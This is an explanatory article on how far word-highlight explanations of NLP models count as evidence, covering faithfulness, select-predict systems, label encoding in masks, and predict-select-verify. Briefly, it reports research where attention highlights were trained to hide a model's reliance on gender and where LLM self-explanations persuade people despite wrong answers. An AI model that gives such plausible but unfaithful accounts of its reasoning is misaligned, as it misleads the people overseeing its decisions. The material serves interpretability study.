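# When a Highlight Explanation Counts as Evidence About a Model

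## What a highlight claims about a model

A highlight explanation marks the parts of an input, usually words in a text, that supposedly mattered to a machine-learning model's decision. Highlights are appealing because anyone can take them in at a glance. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language, use them for tasks such as checking factual claims, answering questions about a passage and sorting reviews by sentiment. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) discusses highlights alongside free-text explanations, which can use words that aren't in the input, and the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before it answers.

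Some readers treat highlighted words as a summary and assume that the model condensed the text, then based its decision on the condensed version. Others treat them as evidence and assume that the model based its decision on the whole text, with the highlighted words supporting that decision. The highlight looks the same under both accounts of how the model reached its decision, so it is hard for readers to know what they have learned from it.

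### Masks, scores and the components behind them

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of explanation datasets, uses a film review that opens "this film is extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the reviewer won't waste any more words on it. Suppose a sentiment classifier, which sorts text into positive and negative, labels this review negative, and a highlight marks "extraordinarily horrendous".

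The highlight is a mask, a list with a 1 for each highlighted word and a 0 for every other word. The first five values here are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the rest are 0. For an input x and mask h, h ⊙ x is the highlighted text, with every word marked 0 blanked out. The selector is the component or procedure that chooses the mask, and the predictor is the component that outputs the decision. The order in which they run matters. Some systems run the selector first and show the predictor only the selected text, while others let the predictor decide on the full text and then select and verify a highlight.

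Many methods produce attribution scores rather than a mask. Each word gets a number that estimates how much it contributed to the output. Sun lists several ways to get these scores: deleting or replacing a word and measuring how much the output changes, computing how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's numerical representation, fitting a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around this input, or averaging a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. Keeping only the top few words turns the scores into a highlight but loses information. If "horrendous" scores highest, followed by "extraordinarily" at 0.31 and "waste" at 0.29, a two-word highlight includes "extraordinarily" and omits "waste" without showing how close their scores were. Scores for single words also miss combinations. In Sun's fact-checking example, the name "Rodney" matters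 because it occurs in both the claim and the source text, and a separate score for each occurrence does not capture the match.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many authors conflated the two. The highlight "extraordinarily horrendous" is very plausible, and it would be just as plausible if the classifier had learned that very short reviews are usually negative and would have labelled this one negative whatever its adjectives. In that case, the highlight would misdescribe the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it will depart from the model's actual process on some inputs, and it is more useful to ask how far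 and how often it does so for a given task or kind of input.

### Cause and intent

Faithfulness is not enough. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) borrow a distinction from social science, drawing mainly on Tim Miller's survey of how people explain behaviour to one another. Causal attribution assigns a chain of events to a behaviour, while social attribution assigns a purpose or intent to whatever produced it. In "she drank the water because she was thirsty", the drinking is an event and the thirst explains it.

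People readily attribute intent to things. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, participants ascribed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. If a translation system keeps giving "doctor" masculine endings, its users may think it believes that all doctors are men, although it has no explicit system of beliefs. Similarly, a reader who sees "extraordinarily horrendous" highlighted will suppose that it was marked for a purpose, such as picking out the essentials or justifying a verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore prefer "highlight" to the older term "rationale", which implies a human motive.

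On their account, faithfulness covers only the causal half. A fully correct description of the steps can still mislead if the reader attributes a purpose to the steps that the steps do not serve. They call a faithful explanation human-aligned when the process behaves as the attributed purpose would lead one to expect. Because a system's designer controls the steps but not what people read into them, they argue that the designer has to start with the purpose people will expect and design the system to fit it.

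What a reader expects depends partly on what the highlight is for, and the paper sets three uses.

- In a dispute, someone contests a decision. The film's distributor might point at an unmarked sentence and object that the model wrongly ignored it, or point at the marked words and object that they don't justify the label.
- In debugging, a developer wants to know whether the model looked at the wrong part of the text or looked at the right part and drew the wrong conclusion, since the two faults call for different repairs.
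- In taking advice, a user who doesn't know the right answer either trusts the model and learns which passage bears on the question, or trusts it more or less according to whether the marks fall on sensible words.

Not every highlight can support these uses. The distributor's complaint about the ignored sentence holds only if unmarked text played no part in the decision, which is a strong assumption to base on a few coloured words.

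### Eight claims

Jacovi and Goldberg listed eight claims that readers might be assuming when they see a highlight. For the film review, the claims are as follows.

1. The marked text supports the decision. "Extraordinarily horrendous" pushed the classifier towards "negative", perhaps along with much else. This is a modest claim, and it leaves open how much the words contributed.
2. The selector chose the marked text after the decision. The verdict existed first, and the selector then looked for words to back it.
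3. The marked text is sufficient for the decision. Given those two words and nothing else, the predictor would still answer "negative". Support does not guarantee this, since a word can push towards a verdict without being able to carry it alone.
4. The selector chose the marked text irrespective of the decision. It would have picked out whatever was important in the review, without favouring one verdict over the other.
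5. The selector chose the marked text before the decision. This concerns order, where claim 4 concerns independence. A selector that runs first but picks words to steer the predictor towards a verdict violates claim 4, and arguably claim 5 as well, since a verdict of sorts already existed.
6. The marked text includes all the information that informed the decision. This goes well beyond sufficiency. The reviewer's refusal to waste more words is also a sign of dislike, and Wiegreffe and Marasović class a highlight that omits it as not comprehensive. If the refusal influenced the classifier too, the two marked words could be sufficient and still not be everything.
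7. The pattern of marks is sufficient by itself for the predictor to make the decision. The selector might mark words near the start of negative reviews and near the end of positive ones, and the predictor would recover the verdict from the positions without using the words.
8. The marked text explains nothing whatsoever.

Claims 1 to 3 make up the evidence reading. Claims 3 to 6 make up the summary reading, in which the selector works like someone taking notes before the question is asked. Hardly any reader would assume claims 7 and 8, which describe how a highlight fails.

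The two readings cannot both be true of a single decision, because claim 2 places the selection after the decision and claim 5 places it before. Only the summary reading, through claim 6, lets the distributor conclude that the model ignored an unmarked sentence. On the evidence reading, that sentence may have strongly influenced the decision, and the selector may have picked other words that also support the verdict. Likewise, on the evidence reading, a developer who finds the marks on the wrong passage cannot rule out that the model also used the right one.

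Claim 3 belongs to both readings. The obvious way to test a highlight is to hide everything else, run the predictor again and see whether it makes the same decision. If it does, the marked text is sufficient in that setting. But a good summary and well-chosen evidence would both pass this test, so passing doesn't show which of the two the highlight is. Jacovi and Goldberg liken highlights taken from attribution scores to claims 1 and 2 without claim 3, because ranking words by contribution does not establish that the top few alone would produce the same decision.

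### When a test result is evidence about the model

So far, "evidence" has meant marked words that support a decision. It can also mean test results that support a claim about the model. A test result supports such a claim to the extent that the result is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Philosophers of science call the general principle the law of likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states that a result favours whichever of two incompatible hypotheses made it more probable, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly.

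Suppose a reader is 50% confident that the classifier's decision rested on "extraordinarily horrendous". The highlight then passes a test that highlights pass 95% of the time when such a claim is true and 90% of the time when it is false. Before the test, the chance that the claim was true and the highlight would pass was 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and the chance that the claim was false and the highlight would pass was 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. The reader's confidence should therefore rise only to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%. If false claims passed only 10% of the time, with the 95% rate unchanged, it should rise to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05), or about 90%.

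| Passes if the claim is true | Passes if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% | 5% |

Both tests have the same 95% in the first column, the figure people tend to quote, but that figure alone tells us very little. If true claims passed a test only 9.5% of the time and false ones 1% of the time, the ratio would be the same as for the stronger test in the table, and a pass would be equally strong evidence. A failure on the weak test is somewhat more informative than a pass, because false claims fail it twice as often as true ones.

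The ratio determines how far belief should move, but the final level also depends on the starting level. Someone who began at 10% would reach only about 51% after a pass on the stronger test.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the classical school of statistics, associated with Ronald Fisher and with Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, rejects the law of likelihood. Some who accept the law take the strict view that the probabilities it uses are well defined only for hypotheses precise enough to fix them. This matters for highlights because "The decision did not rest on the marked words" is not one precise hypothesis. The classifier might have relied on the length of the review, some unmarked phrase, or the positions of the marks, and the pass rate could be different in each case. So the second column in the table is either an average over many ways the highlight could be wrong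 or a figure for one particular rival. The figure for one rival is usually more informative, provided that whoever runs the test names the rival.

If summaries and evidence both pass the sufficiency check 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio between the two readings is 1, and no number of passes will favour either. The same check could be quite strong against a different rival, such as the hypothesis that the selector picked words at random. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) frames a similar worry in causal terms, as a gap between the quantity a paper's narrative implies and the quantity its method recovers. In one of its cases, a claim about what would happen if someone intervened on the model rests only on an observed association.

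### Convincing highlights

Researchers can compare a system's highlights with ones that people made, but this doesn't test whether the predictor used the marked words. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked highlights, scores overlap by dividing the number of words that both highlights mark by the number that at least one of them marks, and counts a score above 0.5 as a match. If a person marks "extraordinarily horrendous" and the system marks "is extraordinarily horrendous", the overlap is two thirds, which counts as a match. The calculation doesn't involve the predictor, so the score would stay the same if the predictor were replaced with a classifier that relies on review length and the highlights were left unchanged. *ERASER* treats agreement with people as a measure of plausibility and uses separate scores for faithfulness, which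 measure how the predictor's output changes when the marked words are removed and when only the marked words are kept.

A convincing highlight is weak evidence about a model whenever the selector would have produced a convincing highlight anyway. For example, a selector trained to imitate human marking will pick "extraordinarily horrendous" whether or not the predictor used those words, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

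Human highlights are a doubtful standard. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite Carton and colleagues, who found that human highlights were not necessarily sufficient or comprehensive for the predictions of highly accurate models. For some labels, a person also has nothing to highlight, such as when a comment counts as "not a personal attack" because it contains no attack.

Asking people directly whether an explanation is faithful doesn't work either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue in their earlier paper that anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They are also wary of treating better performance on a task as evidence that the explanations are faithful, and they invent a system to show why. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking explanations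 and do better at their task, even though every highlight is false as an account of what the model relied on.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject the demand that highlights be convincing, even though it might weed out highlights of the kind in claim 7, which tend to look strange because the positions of the marks encode the verdict. People explain things for various purposes, including learning, checking someone's understanding, teaching, assigning blame and persuading. Persuasion is a purpose of the person explaining, whereas the person who asked wanted to understand the decision. In practice, if a model really does rely on punctuation, its developer needs to see a highlight full of commas, which a selector designed to produce convincing highlights would hide.

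Highlights have convinced people even when they did not reflect the real grounds of a model's decision. In a human study by Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), reported in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, people judged from the highlighted words that a model did not use gender when it relied on gender heavily. Explanations that language models write about their own answers raise the same problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) proposes crediting a model that writes convincing reasons with generating rationales, but not with explaining its decision. It notes that people, too, can give convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly switched.

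How much this matters depends on what people use the explanation to decide. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. An absurd-looking explanation would at least make the judge hesitate. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

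## Selecting text first and predicting from it

The simplest way to tie a highlight to a decision is to give the predictor nothing else to read. In a select-predict system, the selector reads the whole input and outputs a mask, the system blanks out every word marked 0, and the predictor decides from whatever is left. As a formula, the decision is

m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x),

where m_s is the selector and m_p is the predictor. With the film review from the previous section, m_s might keep "extraordinarily horrendous", and m_p would then have two words and a row of blanks to go on. However complicated m_p is, it cannot have read the remark about wasting words.

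### Learning what to select

Most datasets label each text without marking the words that matter, so the selector has to learn from the labels. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced this approach, using beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. They trained the selector and the predictor together to minimise a single cost:

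cost = squared prediction error + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped words)

The first term favours accuracy, the second favours short highlights, and the third favours phrases over scattered words. Keeping "extraordinarily horrendous" takes two switches between kept and dropped words, while keeping "extraordinarily" and "waste" takes four, so the second highlight gets a larger penalty even though both keep two words.

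Neural networks usually learn through many small adjustments, each of which lowers the loss a little, but a mask of 0s and 1s can't change by a small amount. Trying every mask is impractical because a review of 145 words, roughly the average in this dataset, has more than 10⁴³ possible masks. Lei and colleagues therefore had the selector output a probability for each word, sampled a few masks from those probabilities, and adjusted the selector to make the masks with lower loss more likely. This technique, called REINFORCE, is noisy and sensitive to its settings.

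Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the random yes/no choices with gates that can take any value from 0 to 1. They start from a probability distribution between 0 and 1, stretch it slightly past both ends, then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Many gates end up at exactly 0 or 1, yet a gate's value still responds smoothly to small changes in the selector, so ordinary training works. Researchers can also specify what share of the text to keep. If a gate is between 0 and 1, the predictor receives its word at partial strength, so the highlight is not always a strict yes/no mask.

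In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) did not use joint training. Their method, FRESH, first trains an ordinary classifier on full texts and uses it only to score words, for example by how much attention the classifier gives them. A simple rule then keeps the top-scoring words or the top-scoring unbroken passage, and a new predictor learns the task from the extracted text alone. Jain and colleagues found FRESH easier to train and more accurate than the joint systems.

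Most of the problems with select-predict arise because the labels shape the selector, as they do in all three methods. Lei and Bastings each train the selector to reduce prediction error, and FRESH takes its scores from a model that has already learned the task.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

Jain and colleagues call their highlights faithful by construction because the final predictor receives only the extracted words. Its input is limited to those words even if the scores used to select them describe the first classifier poorly.

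The predictor is guaranteed to use only the marked words, but the selector reads the whole text to choose them. If someone edits an unmarked sentence, the selector may choose different words, and the decision may change. So if the film's distributor objects that the model ignored a sentence, the distributor could be wrong even though the predictor never received that sentence.

The construction also makes it useless to check whether the highlight alone reproduces the decision. The system made the decision by running the predictor on the highlight alone, so running it again will always give the same result if nothing in the system is random. Because every highlight passes this test, passing has a likelihood ratio of 1, whatever the rival hypotheses are.

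Lei and colleagues describe their highlights as both justifications and summaries. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a select-predict system can guarantee neither. If the system works as intended, it selects text before making a prediction, so it can't have chosen the text as evidence for that prediction. The text can serve as a summary only if the selector hasn't already made a prediction of its own, and a selector trained on the labels may well do so. In that case the system predicts, selects, and then predicts again, and the reader never sees the first prediction.

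### Passing the answer through the mask

Once the selector has computed the answer, it can pass it on without choosing any relevant words, for example through the positions of the marks alone, as in claim 7 in the previous section. This is usually called encoding, but Jacovi and Goldberg call such highlights Trojan explanations because they carry information in a form that readers don't expect.

The selector could also encode the class without using positions, by keeping commas for one class and full stops for another, or by varying the number of capital letters. It could also make one class the default. If it marks praise in every positive review and something neutral in every negative one, the predictor can predict "negative" whenever it finds no praise, and the words marked in a negative review don't explain the prediction. The training loss doesn't discourage any of this, since it counts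 only errors, kept words and switches.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether such codes are possible in real systems. They trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decision from the mask alone, without the words. In a second test, the classifier received only the length of the highlighted text and its counts of capital letters, commas, full stops, dashes and other symbols. They compared this classifier with one that received the same measurements of the full text. The table gives results for SST-2, a set of sentences labelled positive or negative, and AG News, a set of news articles on four topics.

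| System | Mask alone, SST-2 (chance: 50%) | Mask alone, AG News (chance: 25%) | Counts, AG News (full text: 41.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 59.7% | 41.4% | 46.8% |
| Bastings and colleagues | 62.8% | 42.4% | 47.7% |
| FRESH | 52.2% | 35.4% | 43.3% |

The results vary between datasets. On IMDB film reviews, the decision could be predicted from the mask produced by Lei and colleagues' system 69.1% of the time, against 50% for chance. On a set of biomedical abstracts with three possible answers, predictions from the same method's masks were at chance.

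Jacovi and Goldberg say that the mask result doesn't prove that the predictor uses the pattern, only that nothing guarantees otherwise. The same caution applies to the counts. Both results can occur without encoding. A mask has one value per word, so it reveals the length of the text, and articles on some topics may be longer. If reviewers tend to leave their complaints until the end, a selector that just marks complaints will also produce masks that reveal the label. Above-chance guessing is therefore fairly likely whether or not the predictor reads the mask, so it is weak evidence of encoding in any particular system. A better test would keep the highlighted words the same, move them to different positions, and check whether the decision changes.

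### A selector that has already decided

The second failure that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, the dominant selector, is harder to spot than highlighted commas or odd positions because its highlights look sensible. In their imagined example, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed that it's so short". The system wrongly labels the review negative and highlights "disappointed".

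In their story, the selector learned to imitate highlights made by people. It also learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews more strongly than "disappointed", which often occurs in phrases like "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would flip the label to positive. But people avoid citing a country's name as a reason for disliking a film, so the selector has learned not to highlight it. The selector infers a negative label from "Iran" and passes "disappointed" to the predictor.

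Suppose, for example, that "disappointed" occurs in 100 training reviews, 60 of them negative, and that the selector highlights the word only in reviews it has already classified as negative on other grounds. If the selector is usually right, nearly every highlighted "disappointed" the predictor receives comes from a review labeled negative. The predictor therefore learns to treat the word as decisive, although the word alone predicts the label only slightly better than chance.

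A developer who saw this highlight would conclude that the model overreacts to "disappointed" and might collect more examples of "not disappointed" to fix this, but the model would still rely on "Iran".

Jacovi and Goldberg's other example is a long, mixed review of a book holder. One imaginary system highlights only the word "nice", and another highlights a range of passages covering the product's good and bad points. Both answer "positive". In the first system, the selector must have done all the weighing, because a predictor that receives only "nice" has nothing left to decide. The highlight therefore can't show whether a user is right to claim that the product's sturdiness played no part in the decision. That claim seems safer with the second system, but only if its selector didn't already determine the answer, and the highlight can't show that either.

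### Lost accuracy

Select-predict systems also tend to make more mistakes than a model of the same design that reads the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg collected figures for the relative increase in error. On SST-2, the increase was about 23% for Lei and colleagues' system, 3% for Bastings and colleagues' and 90% for FRESH. On AG News, it was about 33%, 199% and 50%, respectively. With a 90% increase, an error rate of 10% becomes 19%. Two of the comparisons they collected showed no increase. The figures come from different underlying architectures, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

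People can usually mark the reasons for a decision without getting worse at deciding. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the systems' loss of accuracy to selectors that summarise imperfectly, and to tasks for which a summary isn't much use. One such task is judging whether one sentence follows from another, where dropping a single word can reverse the answer.

The loss of accuracy matters for explanation as well as performance. A hospital that needs the more accurate full-text model can't use highlights from a select-predict system to explain it, because those highlights describe a different model.

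A system might match the accuracy of the full-text model because its highlights contain the words that matter, or because the selector encodes the answer in its choice of highlights. Good accuracy alone is therefore not reassuring, and the second possibility deserves serious attention when the highlights are very short.

### A definition of encoding

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that encoding is the optimal solution to joint training under quite ordinary conditions. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many input parts as classes, and the penalty rises with every part kept, then the optimal solution keeps at most one part of each input. The selector classifies the input, and the predictor gets the class from the selector's choice of which part to keep.

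Jethani and colleagues demonstrated this with L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together, on small images of handwritten digits. L2X kept a single pixel of each image, and its predictor still named the right digit 96.0% of the time. They gave the same pixels to EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained to recognise digits in images with randomly chosen pixels hidden. Random masks carry no information about the digit, so the evaluator could learn only from the pixels' values. It was right 11.4% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

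Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned this gap into a general definition. A highlight gives the predictor two pieces of information: what the selected words are, and the fact that the selector chose them. Let v be a set of positions, x_v the words in those positions, and E_v a variable that equals 1 when the selector chooses exactly that set. The probability of label y given a highlight with words a is then

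q(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1).

The selector encodes if, for some highlights that actually occur, the probability of the label given the words and the fact that the selector picked them differs from q(y | x_v = a), the probability given the words alone.

The four two-word reviews below are a toy example of this. They are equally common, and the selector may keep one word from each. It keeps the first word if the review is positive and the second if it is negative.

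| Review | Label | Word kept |
|---|---|---|
| very good | positive | very |
| not bad | positive | not |
| very bad | negative | bad |
| not good | negative | good |

A predictor trained on these highlights can be right every time by checking which position is filled, even though the word there doesn't predict the label by itself. Half of the reviews that end in "good" are positive, so q(positive | second word is "good") = 1/2. But the selector keeps "good" only in "not good", so q(positive | second word is "good", selector kept it) = 0. The difference between 1/2 and 0 is the encoding. A selector that always kept the first word would not encode, because its choice never varies and so gives no information about the label, and its predictor would be right only half the time.

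The definition also covers the dominant selector. In the invented figures above, the label is negative 60% of the time when "disappointed" occurs and nearly always when the selector has marked it. Puli and colleagues give a similar example, in which a selector reads that the film was "not great" but keeps the word "terrible", which described the reviewer's day. Under this definition, the two failures that Jacovi and Goldberg treat separately are the same failure, though only one of them is easy to spot by eye.

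Encoding also includes a more innocent case, in which a selector leaves out a word that determined which other words mattered. Puli and colleagues wrote reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film, followed either by "that is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the language model Llama 3 for the sentiment and the words behind it, and told it to include every word it had used to make its selection. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 picked the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. A reader of these highlights would think that only the adjective mattered. Llama 3 is not a select-predict system, so encoding is not confined to such systems.

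Encoding is harder to measure than to define. EVAL-X predicts the label from the highlighted words alone, and a selector's score is the average log probability of the correct label. In the two-word case, the selector that uses a code scores ln(1/2), or −0.69, and so does the harmless selector that always keeps the first word. Puli and colleagues prove that the highest possible EVAL-X score always goes to a selector that doesn't encode, which here would be one that keeps both words and scores 0. Below that maximum, a selector that encodes can outscore one that doesn't.

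Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty proportional to how much the selection itself reveals about the label beyond what the selected words reveal. With their penalty weight of 20, the selector with the code drops to about −14.6, and the harmless one stays at −0.69. On real text, trained models have to estimate both parts of the score, so a bad estimate can make a harmless selector look as if it uses a code, or make one that does use a code look harmless.

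The label y can mean the correct answer in the data or the model's own output. Puli and colleagues point out that the literature often does not distinguish the two. Only a result about the model's output is evidence about the model.

### Repairs

Yu and colleagues (2019) added a second predictor that reads only the unselected text, and trained the selector to leave as little useful information there as possible. If the answer can still be predicted from the unselected text, the highlight is incomplete. The method targets claim 6 in the previous section's list, that the marked text includes everything that informed the decision. It should push the selector to mark the remark about wasting words along with "extraordinarily horrendous". It would also catch the code in the two-word reviews, because the blanks in the unselected text also show which words were selected.

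This repair would not catch the reversed adjectives. Once the selector has kept the adjective that describes the film, the other adjective remains, along with the sentence that indicates which one counts. If the two adjectives vary independently, this leftover text gives no information about the film, and the second predictor can only guess. Yet the leftover sentence determined which adjective the selector kept. Puli and colleagues prove the corresponding result for tests that score a highlight by how little the remaining input predicts. The repair can therefore show that unselected text doesn't predict the label, but not that it had no influence.

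Jethani and colleagues' fix, REAL-X, trains the predictor on randomly masked inputs, as EVAL-X does, and trains the selector to choose parts that predictor can work from. Since the predictor never learns from the selector's own masks, it cannot learn a code from them. This supports claim 3, that the marked text is sufficient for the decision, in the sense readers care about, because the predictor relies on the content of the marked parts. On the digit images, REAL-X's predictor was right 93.8% of the time, and EVAL-X was right 86.7% of the time from the same pixels. For two other jointly trained methods, the EVAL-X figures were 50.3% and 56.9%. On synthetic data where one variable determined which others mattered, REAL-X always selected that variable, while the joint methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time.

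However, Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X encoded when they allowed it to select only one part of the input. It left out the controlling variable on at least 80% of inputs in a simulation, and on every picture in a set of composite cat and dog images. This is a serious limitation because highlights are supposed to be short. Training on random masks also doesn't stop the selector from making a decision first and then selecting a word that will produce it. Claims 4 and 5, that the selection was independent of the decision and came before it, remain unsupported.

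FRESH separates the components in a different way. Its predictor learns from the selector's highlights, so it could pick up any pattern in them. But the selector is never trained on the predictor's errors, so training does not push it toward developing a code. Consistent with this account, FRESH's masks revealed the least about the label in the table above, although on the biomedical abstracts they revealed more than those of Lei and colleagues' system. The word scores still come from a model that has learned to predict the label, so FRESH doesn't establish claim 4 either.

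More recent work has concentrated on a training problem called interlocking. If the selector starts with poor highlights, the predictor adapts to them, and its improved performance then reinforces the selector's choices. In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) argue that most earlier fixes, such as sharing components between the two models or guiding them with the full text, only reduce this effect. Their method keeps a population of selectors. It holds each selector fixed while training a new predictor for it from scratch, then combines and mutates the selectors that did best. They report better highlights at comparable accuracy on a synthetic dataset and a hate-speech dataset.

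That breaks the loop, but a selector can still encode the label in its masks. Each new predictor trains on one selector's masks, so a selector that does this will make its predictor very accurate. The search also rewards short, unbroken highlights, which include one-word codes.

Larger language models have made matters worse in some respects. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the pre-trained model BERT with a much simpler recurrent network as the basis for Lei and colleagues' design. On the smell ratings of the beer reviews, BERT's highlights agreed less with human highlights, with an F1 score of 32.0 out of 100 compared with the recurrent network's 41.8. In 47.7% of the test texts, BERT's prediction was right even though the highlight covered at most a fifth of the words people had marked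 and at least 30% of it was punctuation or words like "the" and "of". Encoding would produce results like that, but so would luck, or the fact that a beer's ratings tend to be correlated, which lets a remark about its appearance predict the score for its smell.

Yuan and colleagues blame the way BERT represents words. Each layer mixes in information from the rest of the text, until the words' representations are so similar that the selector struggles to tell them apart. If a predictor received these representations of the selected words, it would also receive traces of the unselected ones, which select-predict is meant to prevent. Yuan and colleagues specify that their predictor gets the selected text itself. Their method uses the earlier layers of one model as the selector and the later layers as the predictor, removes irrelevant words along the way, and uses the full text to steer the predictor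 during training. It improves on earlier methods built on pre-trained models by up to 17% in agreement with human highlights, which measures plausibility rather than what the predictor used.

### A selector with no access to the task

None of these repairs produces a summary in the full sense, because the labels still influence what the selector picks. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a select-predict highlight could count as a summary only if the selector summarised the text without access to the end task. They considered this hard to achieve and knew of no model that had done it.

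Such a selector would support claims 4 and 5, because it couldn't favour an answer to a question it hadn't been given. But its selections might still encode the answer by accident. A general-purpose summariser could mark more words in rambling reviews, and if rambling reviews are mostly negative, a predictor trained on its highlights could learn to predict sentiment from the number of words marked. To support claim 6 as well, the predictor would have to be unable to use the pattern of selection, and the summariser would have to keep any sentence that determines how the others should be read.

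It is also unclear how independent of the prediction task the selector needs to be. A summariser trained on film reviews would learn to keep the verdict, because people usually include it in their summaries, and would then be doing much of the sentiment task without having seen a sentiment label. A summariser that had not learned what matters for the task would often drop text the predictor needs. For example, a summary of a beer review written for no particular purpose might omit the only sentence about smell, leaving the predictor without the text it needs to rate the smell.

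## Predicting first, then selecting and verifying

Since select-predict systems go wrong because the selector runs first, Jacovi and Goldberg propose running it second. They call the new chain predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor reads the full text and decides: ŷ = m_p(x).
2. The selector picks a highlight h.
3. The predictor reads the highlighted text alone and has to reach the same decision: m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

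For the film review, the classifier first reads every word and outputs "negative". The selector then proposes "extraordinarily horrendous", and the classifier runs again on those two words in their original positions, with blanks in place of all the others. If it outputs "negative" again, the highlight is accepted. If not, the selector proposes a different highlight.

The predictor must therefore handle mostly blank texts as well as full ones. Jacovi and Goldberg use BERT because its general training already teaches it to fill in missing words, and they add randomly highlighted texts when training it on the task.

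They argue that this chain guarantees the first three claims in their list, which make up the evidence reading: the marked text supports the decision, the selector chose it after the decision, and it is sufficient for the decision. The chain does guarantee the claims about order and sufficiency, but the claim about support needs a further condition.

### Order, sufficiency and support

Claim 2, that the selection came after the decision, follows from the order of the steps, not from the check. The words "extraordinarily horrendous" would also have passed the check if someone had marked them before the classifier ran. A reader therefore has to know how the system works to rely on claim 2.

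Predicting before selecting also achieves little without verification, and it is easy to have a language model predict first and skip the verification. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to label documents and quote passages as evidence for each label, in either order. On a set of scientific claims, GPT-4 chose the right label 87.0% of the time when the label came first and 83.3% when the quotes came first. The order made no significant difference for Gemini on any of the five datasets.

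Elbakian and Carton also tested passages that people had marked as evidence. GPT-4 judged 90.7% of the scientific claims correctly when given only those passages, and 63.3% when given the documents without them. This shows that the human-marked evidence is usually enough for the right answer. But they did not give a model its own quotes and check that it repeated its own answer. Their label-first condition is predict-select without verification, so it supports claim 2 at most, and only as far as the order in which the model wrote the label and quotes reflects the order in which it determined them.

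The check in step 3 establishes claim 3 almost by definition, but only for one text, one predictor and one way of hiding the unmarked words.

Claim 1 is different. Suppose a simple classifier starts with a score of −1, adds a number for each word it receives, and outputs "positive" if the total is above 0. "Fine" adds 0.5, "horrendous" subtracts 3, and the other words add nothing. The review is "The acting is fine but the film is horrendous."

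| Text the classifier receives | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Whole review | −3.5 | negative |
| "horrendous" | −4 | negative |
| "fine" | −0.5 | negative |
| Only blanks | −1 | negative |

"Fine" passes the check as a highlight for "negative", although it pushes the classifier towards "positive". The classifier outputs "negative" by default, so even an empty highlight would pass. The highlight is therefore sufficient for the "negative" prediction but doesn't support it.

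*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a real brain-scan classifier with such a leaning. It switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the image were blacked out, even though the tumor was still visible. With a classifier like this, a highlight offered as evidence for "healthy" could pass because of the blacking-out.

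It would help if the system also ran the predictor on entirely blank text and counted a pass as support only when the blank text gets a different decision. In the toy classifier, blank text scores −1, which is classified as negative. A highlight for "positive" has to add more than 1 to the score to pass, so its words must have pushed in that direction. A highlight for "negative" gets the same decision as blank text, so the system would need to compare scores instead. "Horrendous" lowers the score from −1 to −4, whereas "fine" raises it.

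Even then, the highlight has only been shown to support the label on its own. Suppose a classifier labels the review "Hardly a disappointing film, but an hour too long" negative because of the length. "Disappointing" alone would probably also get "negative", and blanks might get "positive", so the word would pass both tests. But in the review, "hardly a disappointing film" is praise and may have pushed the classifier toward "positive". To find out what the phrase contributed, someone would have to remove it from the full text and see whether the classifier became more or less confident in "negative".

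### The select-predict failures under the new order

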